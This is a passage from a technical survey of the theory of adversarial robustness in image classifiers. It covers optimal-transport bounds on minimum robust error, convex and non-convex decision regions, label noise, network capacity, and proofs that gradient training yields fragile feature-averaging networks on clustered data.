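In the example, the optimal plan moves 1 to 2 and 6 to 7, which are within the allowed distance, and 0 to 12, which is not. A third of the mass travels too far, so D = 1/3 and R = 1/3, which is two errors out of six. Without an attacker, the formula gives the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

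*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog) gives a short proof. Suppose a classifier answers "B" inside some region. Under attack, it is right about the examples of B that lie more than ε inside the region, and wrong about the examples of A that lie in the region or within ε of it. Its robust error is therefore ½ − ½(B's mass in the region shrunk by ε − A's mass in the region enlarged by ε). By Strassen's theorem, the largest possible difference between these masses, over all regions, is D.

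The example also shows that the gap is a poor guide to the minimum error at larger budgets. The gap is 1, so the minimum error is zero up to a budget of 0.5. There it jumps to 1/3 and stays at that level until the budget reaches 3, when the attacker can pair off all six examples and no classifier can beat guessing. Another common measure of separation, the average distance the mass has to travel, is 4.7. Pydi and Jog also derived a bound from this average, but it is much weaker. At a budget of 3, it guarantees an error of only 11%, while the true minimum is 50%.

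### The minimum error for digits and photographs

On image datasets, the minimum error stays at zero up to large budgets. The ℓ∞ figures below come from Bhagoji and colleagues. The ℓ2 figures come from *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), a later paper that applied the same idea to a different loss.

| Two-class task | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
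| ℓ∞ budget at which errors become unavoidable (2,000 images per class) | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| ℓ2 budget at which errors become unavoidable (5,000 images per class) | about 3.0 | about 4.0 |

For MNIST, the ℓ∞ bound stays at zero until the budget is almost large enough for an attacker to turn every image uniformly grey. For another pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Pydi and Jog found a minimum of zero for ℓ∞ budgets as high as 40/255, or about 0.16. Bhagoji and colleagues reported in 2019 that defences for CIFAR-10 had shown robust classification only up to 0.1.

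Trained networks sometimes come close to the minimum possible loss. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss* measured cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability a network gives to the correct label. For two classes of clothing images and an ℓ2 budget of 5.0, no classifier can achieve an average loss below 0.401 on the training images, and guessing gives 0.693. An adversarially trained network reached 0.451. Training the network on probabilities based on the optimal classifier's output, instead of definite labels, lowered its loss to 0.419. On CIFAR-10, the networks were much further from the minimum.

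### More than two classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the bound to any number of classes. With three or more classes, the bound depends on more than which pairs of examples conflict. Suppose three equally common examples, each of a different class, form a triangle with sides of length 2. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the attacker can move any two of them to the same point. Moving all three to the same point requires a budget of about 1.15, the distance from each corner to the centre.

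With a budget between 1 and 1.15, the best strategy is to pick randomly between two examples' labels, with equal probability, wherever both examples could have ended up. This classifier is right half the time. A classifier that always gives the same answer at the same point can be right about only one of the three examples. Above 1.15, random answers no longer help, and the best possible accuracy is one third for both kinds of classifier.

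To find the minimum error, Dai and colleagues list every set of examples from different classes that an attacker can move to the same point. In each set, the probabilities of classifying each example correctly add up to at most 1. The best robust accuracy is the highest average probability within these limits. The number of sets grows so quickly that they computed the exact minimum only for three-class tasks. For all ten classes, they computed lower and upper bounds, which nearly coincided at the budgets used in practice.

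On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, there were about 3 million conflicting sets of three images and 10 million of four. Adding them to the conflicting pairs did not change the computed bound.

Trained networks had errors far above the minimum. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a budget where the minimum error was close to zero, the network's error under attack did not fall much below 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing among the three classes. Larger networks reduced the error only slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones.

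The best models with provable robustness also had high error. On MNIST, their error was 27% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it was 60% at 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. Dai and colleagues give the minimum error as zero in all four cases.

### Samples and supports

All these gaps and minimum errors are computed from samples, and a sample can be well separated even when the underlying classes are not. For an extreme example, suppose we draw 5,000 examples of each of two classes from the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 784 dimensions. No classifier can label new examples better than chance. But two random points are about 40 apart on average, and this distance varies so little that even the closest of the 25 million pairs from opposite classes is about 34 apart. The sample is therefore r-separated with r = 17, and the minimum error computed from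 it is zero for every budget below 17.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss* found a milder form of this effect. For two overlapping Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, the minimum loss computed from samples was zero at budgets where the true minimum was already positive. The discrepancy grew with the number of dimensions. For images, where the true minimum is unknown, the computed minimum rose with the number of images.

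Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about supports, but they measured only samples. They point out that test images are also far from training images of other classes. They argue that if the supports do come close, the close images must be too rare to appear in the test set, so high robust accuracy there should still be possible.

However, the two identical Gaussian clouds would pass the same check, because new examples would also be about 34 away from all the old ones. Classes of photographs do not overlap completely like this, since networks label new CIFAR-10 images with 95% accuracy, but they could still nearly touch.

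Pydi and Jog also warn that the true minimum error may be above zero at large budgets. To see how the bound would change if the classes were more spread out, they replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. With the widest clouds they report, the minimum error on CIFAR-10 was 25% at an ℓ2 budget of 3, compared with zero for the images alone. The spread of these clouds is half the average distance between images from opposite classes. By the formula for two Gaussian classes, two clouds at that distance would be confused 16% of the time even without an attacker. The result is therefore informative about training on images with heavy added noise, but not a realistic estimate for photographs.

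### Between the neighbours

The distance to the nearest example of the other class may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an example lies at (0, 0.5) in a plane, and the two nearest examples of the other class are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Each is 2.06 away, so half the distance is 1.03. But a change of only 0.5 moves the example onto the line between them. If the other class also occupies that line, the true gap is much smaller than the distance measured from the sample. If it does not, a robust boundary has to bend around the two examples.

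In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones measured this gap for images. For each training image, they took as many nearest neighbours from another class as there are input dimensions. They then computed the ℓ2 distance from the image to the neighbours' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. They propose the smallest such distance in a dataset as the limit on the perturbation budget.

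| Dataset | Half the smallest gap (ℓ2) | Smallest distance to a hull (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Clothing images | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |

Kienitz and colleagues conclude that the usable radius is less than half the nearest-neighbour distance for common benchmarks. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not for MNIST or the clothing images. On CIFAR-10, only 132 of the 450,000 pairings of an image with another class had that class's hull closer to the image than half the smallest gap.

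Whether the distance to the hull limits robustness is also debatable. Most of the closest points in the CIFAR-10 hulls were strongly blurred versions of the original image with no recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues argue that training a network to give such a point the original label amounts to training on wrong labels. They report that training with budgets above their limit made networks less robust and less accurate on new images.

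If a blurred image belongs to no class, a classifier can give it any label without losing accuracy. The theorem of Yang and colleagues still guarantees a robust classifier for the training images, so the distance to the hull is better evidence about how complicated a robust boundary must be than about whether one exists. In two comparisons, ordinary networks gave the blurred images the original image's label 62% and 52% of the time, while robust networks did so 79% and 93% of the time. Kienitz and colleagues take this as evidence that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

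They also found that the two closest MNIST images of different classes are 2.4 apart, so an attacker with any budget above 1.2 can merge at least one pair. The minimum error that Dai and colleagues report as zero at budgets of 1.52 and 2.0 therefore can't be exactly zero, and neither can the CIFAR-10 figure at 2.0. Such pairs must be too rare to visibly affect the error rate.

### Mislabelled examples

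A wrong label can destroy the gap between classes locally. If someone labels a handwritten 3 as a 5, the nearest images with a different label are correctly labelled 3s. A classifier that fits the wrong label must put a boundary between this image and the 3s around it, which makes those 3s vulnerable. Ordinary test accuracy may barely fall, because the misclassified region can be tiny.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that with enough data this happens to every classifier that fits all its training labels, whatever the distribution. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η. Choose any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If the number of training examples is at least

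(8N / μη) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ an attacker with budget ε can cause errors on at least μ/4 of all inputs.

The proof uses the fact that any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so a single mislabelled example in a ball endangers every correctly labelled input of the same true class there. Paleka and Sanyal show that a limited number of balls, each with a fair amount of data from one class, cover much of the region. With enough training data, these balls are all likely to contain a mislabelled example.

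The number of examples the theorem requires depends heavily on how the data are spread out. If a fifth of the data lies in a small cube that a single ball covers, and 1% of labels are wrong, about 15,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that at least 5% of inputs are vulnerable. But if the region to be covered is the whole input space of MNIST and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2, the theorem requires more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples.

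In experiments, label noise made networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images much more vulnerable. The theorem cannot explain this, and Paleka and Sanyal proved that no general theorem of this kind could. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they showed that some classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and still has almost no adversarial examples. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can fit each wrong label in a tiny region around its point, and small perturbations move hardly any other inputs into these regions. The stronger effect in experiments must therefore come from other properties of the data or from how networks fit wrong labels.

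A classifier can avoid the problem by not fitting the wrong labels, and Paleka and Sanyal cite evidence that adversarially trained classifiers do not memorise them. They also proved that random errors are nearly as harmful as errors chosen by an attacker, given slightly more data and a slightly larger budget. In their experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less damage than random errors at the same rate.

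## Convex and non-convex classes

If a classifier labels every example of two classes correctly, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example is at most half the gap between the classes. Depending on the shapes of the classes, a flat boundary may reach this limit, or the boundary may have to bend around many examples.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips passes outside it. A set is connected if a continuous path inside the set joins any two of its points, so a crescent is connected. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of the set's points.

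Convexity can be a property of the data or of the classifier. A class has a convex support if every blend of two possible examples is also a possible example. Classes of photographs are unlikely to have convex supports, since a blend of two photographs of cats in different poses looks like a double exposure. A classifier's decision region for a label is the set of all inputs that get that label, including static and other inputs that belong to no class, so its shape can differ from that of the support. For example, a convex region can contain a class of scattered points, and a wavy boundary between two round classes creates non-convex regions. With only two classes, both regions can be convex only if the boundary is flat.

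### When a flat boundary is best

Suppose two classes have convex supports that do not overlap and are compact, meaning bounded and including their own edges. Let p and q be the closest pair of points from the two classes, a distance g apart. A flat boundary that crosses the line from p to q at its midpoint, at right angles, is g/2 from both points.

No example is closer to the boundary than p and q. Suppose the first class had a point p′ that was nearer the boundary than p, or beyond it. Since the class is convex, it would contain the line segment from p to p′. Points on this segment close enough to p would be closer to q than p is, which is impossible because p and q are the closest pair. The same argument works for the second class, so every example is at least g/2 from the boundary.

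This is a version of the separating-hyperplane theorem. A classifier's minimum margin is the smallest distance from any example to the boundary, and for convex classes a linear classifier achieves the largest possible minimum margin. The result also holds in the ℓ∞ norm, though the best linear boundary may have a different orientation.

Even when a flat boundary has the largest possible minimum margin, a curved one can be farther from the examples that aren't closest to it. Suppose one class fills the line segment from (−10, 1) to (10, 1) in a plane, and the other is the single point (0, −1). The best flat boundary is the horizontal axis, at distance 1 from every example. If we instead assign each input to the nearest class, the boundary near the origin is a parabola. It has the same minimum margin, but the ends of the segment are about 7.7 from it. So even for convex classes, a linear classifier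 may not have the largest average distance to the boundary, the measure Fawzi and colleagues used in their theorems about class means.

### What a flat boundary wastes

A flat boundary with a whole class on one side also has the convex hull of that class on the same side. The largest minimum margin of a linear classifier is therefore half the distance between the two hulls, as *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* proves. SVMs can use this fact. *Optimization Over Zonotopes and Training Support Vector Machines* explains that finding the widest empty strip between two classes is the dual of finding the closest points of their hulls.

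When classes are not convex, their convex hulls may be closer together than the classes themselves. If the hulls are still disjoint, a linear classifier can be fully accurate, but its margin will be smaller than a curved boundary's could be. If the hulls meet, no linear classifier is fully accurate, because some weighted average of examples from one class equals a weighted average of examples from the other. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of examples is the same weighted average of their scores, so a fully accurate one would have to give this shared point both a positive and a negative score.

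The images of a single line illustrate both cases. With 25 pixels and a brightness bias of 0.02, the class means are 0.2 apart. No two points from the different classes' convex hulls are closer than this, because the pixel values always add up to 5.5 in one hull and 4.5 in the other. The largest margin a linear classifier can achieve is therefore 0.1.

The images are much further apart than the convex hulls of their classes. Between any two images of opposite classes, four pixels differ by 1.04, four by 0.96 and the other 17 by 0.04. The squared distance is 8.04, so the largest possible margin, half the distance, is 1.42. The best linear classifier's margin is 93% smaller. Without the bias, the hulls meet at the shared mean, but half the distance between opposite-class images is still 1.41.

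In practice, the hulls often overlap. An SVM can limit the weight of any one example in the averages, which shrinks each hull towards the class mean, and then separate these reduced hulls. This helps if a few stray examples cause the overlap, but it doesn't help with the unbiased line images, because a reduced hull always contains the class mean and the two means coincide.

### One convex region

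Requiring only one of the two decision regions to be convex is less restrictive than requiring a flat boundary. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, call an ordered pair of classes convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of the second class and none of the first. The order matters because, if one class surrounds the other, as with concentric spheres, a convex set can contain the inner class alone but not the outer class alone.

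To have a margin of m, the convex region must contain every point within m of the second class. Because the region is convex, it must also contain every point within m of that class's convex hull. The best minimum margin is therefore half the distance from the hull to the nearest example of the first class. For the line images, the nearest point in the hull is the uniform grey average, at a distance of about 2. The table shows the best minimum ℓ2 margin for each kind of boundary.

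| Boundary | Bias of 0.02 | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.10 | Impossible |
| Edge of one convex region | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any shape | 1.42 | 1.41 |

These limits are geometric and hold for any data of the stated shape, but whether real images are convexly separable has to be measured. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set as a weighted average of the dog images, and each dog image as a weighted average of the cat images. Every attempt left a clear error, so the training images of these two classes are convexly separable in both directions. The convex hulls of the two classes may still intersect, because a weighted average of several cat images could equal a weighted average of several dog images.

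This does not show that cats and dogs in general are convexly separable. In a space with enough dimensions, even points with meaningless labels are. Pfrommer and colleagues considered M points of one class and N of another, all drawn from the same uniform distribution in d dimensions. They proved that the classes are convexly separable with probability 1 if d is at least M + N, and otherwise with a probability of at least

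1 − (1 − M!N!/(M + N)!)^d.

However, the theorem does not explain the result for CIFAR-10. With 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs in 3,072 dimensions, d is less than M + N, and the formula gives a probability of practically zero.

Pfrommer and colleagues also studied input-convex networks, whose score g(x) is a convex function of the input. The simplest way to ensure this is to use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, and allow only non-negative weights after the first layer. The network assigns the second class wherever the score is zero or less, and this region is always convex. They proved that at least one such network labels every cat and dog in the training set correctly. But the one they trained was right on only 73.4% of the training images, and they challenged other researchers to reach 100%.

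Convexity also makes robustness easy to prove. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so if g(x) is positive, it stays positive under every change smaller than

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖∗,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient and ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the attacker's norm (ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks). On CIFAR-10, this calculation took about 0.002 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing, a rival method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, took nearly 6 seconds.

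The guarantee covers only the class outside the convex region. This is enough for a spam filter, for example, because spammers only try to pass spam off as ordinary mail. For cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues improved accuracy by also giving the network the absolute difference between each pixel and the average brightness. The decision region may then no longer be convex in the space of images, but a similar guarantee holds. Their guaranteed distances were comparable to those of rival methods for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and as good or better for ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of absolute changes.

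### The regions that networks learn

The decision regions of an ordinary ReLU network are unions of convex pieces with flat sides, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Such a union can have almost any shape. It can consist of separate parts, though under certain conditions this requires at least one layer with more units than the input has dimensions.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, examined the classification regions of CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. They took two inputs with the same predicted label and tried to connect them with a straight line. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint back into the region by the smallest change they could find, then repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, and for every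 pair in which the second input was an adversarial example made from another class's image or from random noise. This suggests that adversarial examples are connected to the main region of their predicted class rather than sitting in isolated pockets.

The regions were connected but not convex. A random weighted average of two images with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more images usually did not.

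Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary curves near CIFAR-10 images in two smaller networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, which were largely the same for different images. The networks were much more sensitive to noise in these few directions. The 200 most curved directions, out of 3,072, accounted for 64% of the length of adversarial changes in one network and 60% in the other, compared with 25% for random noise. For the difference between two images, the figures were 10% and 9%. This may be why a straight line between two images usually stays in the region while a much shorter adversarial change leaves it. These measurements show that curvature and vulnerability occur together, but not that one causes the other.

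Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in decision regions. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which every point had that label. Where a point had another label, they moved it back into the region and used a finer mesh. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. As a check, they ran the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole, where it correctly failed except when the hole was too small for the mesh to resolve.

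Such surfaces show that the regions have no detectable holes around these loops, but a region without holes need not be convex. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that it also need not be robust, since its boundary can still pass close to many images.

Decision regions can also be convex in a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from the input. The last layer usually scores each class with a linear function and picks the highest score, which makes its regions convex. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues measured convexity in the earlier layers in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). They took the representations of two inputs with the same predicted label, passed ten evenly spaced points between them through the rest of the network, and counted how many kept the label. In a second test, they linked each input to its ten nearest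 neighbours and measured how much of the shortest path between two inputs of the same class stayed within that class.

Both scores were well above chance in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and blood cells. They generally rose when the researchers trained the networks further on the labels. After this training, the networks were somewhat better at recognising classes whose regions were more convex before it, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24.

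Tětková and colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness. Convexity in a representation can't guarantee robustness, because vulnerable networks also have convex regions in their last layer. The earlier layers may turn a tiny change to an image into a large change in its representation. Direct evidence on convexity and robustness is scarce. The most direct test would change the convexity of the classes while keeping the gap between them fixed, and none of these experiments did that.

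### The cost of a curved boundary

A more complicated boundary may be robust when a flat one is not, but the classifier must be able to represent it. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks in which simple classifiers are accurate but only more complex ones are robust.

In one of these tasks, every input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Each number independently matches the label, also +1 or −1, with probability 0.51. A linear classifier that adds up the numbers is very accurate if n is large. With n = 40,000, the sum averages 800 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 200, so errors are extremely rare. But an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial error under this attack, however large n is. The attack has no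 effect on a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1.

Both classes can produce any list, so their convex hulls are identical and no classifier is right every time. The linear classifier is accurate only because misleading lists are rare. Linear classifiers that use more of the numbers are more accurate but easier to attack. This conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the choice of classifier family rather than the data, since it disappears when classifiers can round the numbers.

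Rounding takes little computation, but robust classification can require far more. In Nakkiran's second task, the input is a random string of bits, and the label is a function of the string that takes exponential time to compute. An extra coordinate encodes the label, but so weakly that an attacker can erase it. Without an attack, a simple classifier can read this coordinate and be perfectly accurate. Under attack, a classifier has to compute the hard function, so a robust classifier exists but is impractical. Nakkiran considers such a function unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a similar problem could arise with a function that is merely too hard for networks of a given size.

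Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that a wide gap and a flat boundary between the classes do not guarantee that a network of reasonable size can be robust. Their construction is an extreme case of disjoint hulls that nearly touch. They start with a grid that has spacing 0.2 and five positions along each axis except the last, and assign each grid point to one of two classes arbitrarily. They then shift one class up along the last axis by a tiny amount and the other down.

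A flat boundary between the two layers classifies every example correctly, but its margin is only as large as the tiny shift. The examples are still at least 0.2 apart, so some classifier has a margin of 0.1. That classifier's boundary must pass below some grid points and above their neighbours, following the arbitrary assignment of classes.

In d dimensions the grid has 5^(d−1) points, which is about 2 million for d = 10 and about 10⁵⁴⁷ for d = 784. To be robust for every assignment, a family of networks would have to be able to produce every possible labelling of these points. The number of parameters limits how many labellings a network can produce, so it must grow exponentially with d. Li and colleagues showed that this holds even if the networks may misclassify a small share of the examples. For data on a k-dimensional surface, the number of parameters needed can still grow exponentially,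 but with k instead of d.

A finite training set is far easier to fit robustly. Li and colleagues proved that a network with roughly N × d parameters can be robust on N well-separated training examples if the attack budget is less than a quarter of the gap. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) lowers this to about √N parameters for a small enough budget. According to *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025), a width that grows with the logarithm of N is necessary and sufficient for networks narrower than the input to withstand a fixed budget.

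This difference fits what happens in practice on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy on test images is much lower. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network capacity causes the shortfall, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute it to the training methods.

Neither the theorem alone nor experiments with larger networks can settle this dispute. The theorem shows that some arrangements of two classes require enormous networks, but photographs may be arranged more simply than an arbitrary pattern on a grid. The larger networks that Dai and colleagues trained were hardly more robust than smaller ones, which suggests that moderate increases in size are not enough. But if classifying photographs robustly required exponentially many parameters, no network that researchers can train would be large enough to show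 the benefit.

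## Classes made of several clusters

For some artificial data in which each class consists of several well-separated clusters, a small robust network exists, but ordinary training provably leads to a fragile one. For photographs, it is hard to tell whether training is also the cause or whether the networks are too small to be robust.

### Modes, classes and features

A mode, or cluster, is one of the separate dense groups of examples that make up a class. If the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, each of the two classes has at least five modes, one for each digit. The odd class may well have more, since some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others don't. The number of modes depends on how finely one divides the examples, so theorists usually assume a number and draw each class from that many Gaussian distributions.

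A class with one mode can be non-convex, like the crescent, and a class with a convex support can have two modes if its examples are common in two places and rare, but possible, in between.

The number of modes also differs from the number of features, which are properties of an input that help a classifier. In Nakkiran's lists of +1s and −1s, each class has thousands of weakly informative features but no separate clusters. However, research on clusters often uses "feature" to mean the centre of a cluster, as in "feature averaging", where a trained network uses the average of a class's cluster centres instead of the individual centres.

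### Two networks for the same clusters

The standard model has k orthogonal cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ in d dimensions, each of length √d. In the simplest case, half the centres belong to the positive class and half to the negative. Each data point is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension.

In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, any two centres are √(2d) = 78.4 apart. The noise has length about 55, but it moves an example by only about 1 along any given direction. The clusters are therefore easy to tell apart, and we can ignore the noise in a rough calculation.

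A feature-averaging network needs only two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − ReLU(Σ₋ μⱼ·x),

where Σ₊ adds up the positive centres and Σ₋ the negative ones. At a positive centre the first sum is d and the second is 0. Now suppose an attacker subtracts a small multiple t of every positive centre and adds the same multiple of every negative centre. The first sum falls to d(1 − tk/2) and the second rises to dtk/2, so they are equal when t = 1/k. The whole change consists of k perpendicular pieces of length √d/k, which makes it √(d/k) long. Each piece is tiny if there are many clusters, but they all push the score in the same direction, just as small changes to many pixels do with a linear classifier.

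| Clusters in total (k) | Clusters per class | Half the distance between centres | Change that defeats the averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 39.2 | 5.5 |

Averaging does not reduce robustness when each class has one cluster. With more clusters per class, the averaging network becomes less robust, even though the gap between the classes stays the same.

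The last column is also half the distance between the class means. The average of many perpendicular centres is close to the origin, so adding clusters moves both class means towards the origin and towards each other. In this model, more modes therefore also make the classes less distinguishable. The class means are the closest points of the two convex hulls of the centres, so the averaging network is exactly as robust as the best flat boundary.

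A network with one neuron per cluster can do better:

g(x) = Σ₊ ReLU(μⱼ·x − d/2) − Σ₋ ReLU(μⱼ·x − d/2),

where the sums now run over separate neurons. The bias of −d/2 keeps a neuron silent unless the input closely matches its centre. At any centre, exactly one neuron is active, and an attacker has to move the input by √d/2, or 27.7, to switch it off or to switch on another. This distance doesn't depend on the number of clusters. With two clusters the averaging network is actually the more robust of the two, but with 100 the separate neurons are five times as robust.

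### Why training prefers the fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, gave the first proof of this kind, for single training points in place of clusters. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their starting point was a result of Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training makes its weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

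minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ stands for all the network's parameters, N for its score and yᵢ for the label, +1 or −1. In other words, training tends towards small parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this would place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For a network it need not.

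Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training points, one along each axis at distance √d from the origin, half of them labeled positive. They compare two networks with one neuron per point. The first has biases, like g above, while the second has no biases and weights half as long. Both give every point a score of exactly 1 or −1, so the second is better by the training criterion.

But without biases, each point lies exactly at the threshold where all the other neurons switch on. An attacker can change a positive point's score from 1 to −1 by adding a small multiple of every negative point to it, a total change of length only 2.8. In the first network, no change shorter than √d/2, again 27.7 in 3,072 dimensions, can alter the answer. A separate neuron for every point is therefore not enough for robustness, which comes from the biases, and the training criterion penalises biases.

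The criterion also favours merging neurons. With ten perpendicular clusters and no biases, a network with one neuron per cluster needs a squared parameter length at least 2.2 times that of a network with one neuron per class to produce the same scores.

The theorem covers every stationary point of the problem. If m training points are nearly perpendicular and each class contains a substantial fraction of them, a perturbation of order √(d/m) can change the network's prediction on every training point. The attacker can use the same direction for all of them, the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones, with its sign reversed for negative points. The result holds for networks of any width and for any initial weights from which training succeeds.

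However, the theorem requires fewer training points than dimensions, at most about d/3 even if the points are exactly perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets, with up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and random labels. At least 92% of the points ended up with scores within 10% of the lowest score, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped the network's answer on all of these points. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

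### From points to clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, showed that for clustered data, a trained network's fragility extends from its training points to new examples. They allowed many training examples per cluster and required only the centres to be nearly perpendicular. If the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, any network to which gradient flow can converge will label almost all new examples correctly. But if each class also has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) flips the network's answer on almost all new examples. They also constructed a network with k neurons that withstands changes of up to √d/8.

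The harmful direction is now the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. It depends on the distribution, not the training examples, so networks trained on separate samples are vulnerable in the same direction. If digits resemble such clusters, this would explain why many of Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on the other half of the data.

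Frei and colleagues compare these networks with a rule that labels each input by its nearest training example. If the clusters are tight, both methods classify new examples correctly, but an attacker needs a change of order √d to make the nearest-neighbour rule misclassify an input. The same training set can therefore produce a robust or a fragile classifier, depending on the learning method, so a lack of data can't explain the networks' fragility. A lack of neurons can't explain it either, since the result holds for any width.

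These proofs require a strong restriction on the data. With a noise level of 1, ten perpendicular clusters need about 50 million dimensions to meet Frei and colleagues' condition. If the noise is only 1/√d in each dimension, nine clusters fit into 3,072 dimensions.

### How feature averaging arises

These theorems show that trained networks are fragile but don't describe their weights. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that a two-layer network trained from small initial weights converges to the averaging network, and supported this with experiments on synthetic data. They also replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and showed that gradient training then produces a robust network on clustered data. Raising a neuron's response to a power makes one large match count for more than many small ones, which weakens an attack spread over all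 the clusters.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture in a slightly simpler setting. They trained only the first layer and fixed the output weights, so half the neurons always count towards the positive class and half towards the negative class. Their other main assumptions are:

- The centres are exactly perpendicular and equally long.
- The number of dimensions d is at least of order k¹⁰, and the number of training examples at least of order k⁷.
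- The number of neurons is proportional to k.
- The initial weights are random and very small, and the learning rate is at most of order 1/d².

Under these conditions, the weights of every positive neuron are close to the same multiple of Σ₊ μⱼ, and those of every negative neuron are close to the same multiple of Σ₋ μⱼ. The biases stay small. The network is almost perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs, but its robust accuracy is almost zero at a budget of order √(d/k). Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies after a finite number of steps, which matters because convergence to a stationary point can be extremely slow.

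The proof tracks how the weights change during training. At each step, a small multiple of every training example that activates a neuron is added to that neuron's weights. The multiple is positive for examples from the neuron's class and negative for the others, and it is larger in magnitude for examples on which the network still has a high loss.

The initial weights are tiny, so the first step is much larger than they are. From then on, every positive neuron is active on every positive training example. All the positive neurons therefore receive the same updates, and training does not push any of them to specialise in one cluster.

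The clusters of a class also keep similar scores during training. If the scores of one cluster fell behind, its examples would have a higher loss and would change the weights more until the scores caught up. As a result, each neuron's weights contain all the centres of the class in nearly equal amounts, which grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Examples of the opposite class hardly affect the neuron, because they stop changing its weights once it is inactive on them.

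For ten clusters, d = k¹⁰ would mean ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues chose the exponents to simplify the calculations and don't claim they are the smallest possible. In their simulations, averaging occurred with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, using ten neurons and 1,000 training examples. It also occurred with 50,000 examples, with centres of unequal length and with centres that were only nearly perpendicular. But it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights.

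Larger initial weights would not necessarily solve the problem, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues does not depend on them. A network that avoids averaging early in training may still end up fragile.

A robust network for the grid of Li, Jin and colleagues can require exponentially many parameters, but a robust network for the clusters requires only one neuron per cluster. For clustered data, a small family of networks includes a robust one, but training does not find it.

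### Training on cluster labels

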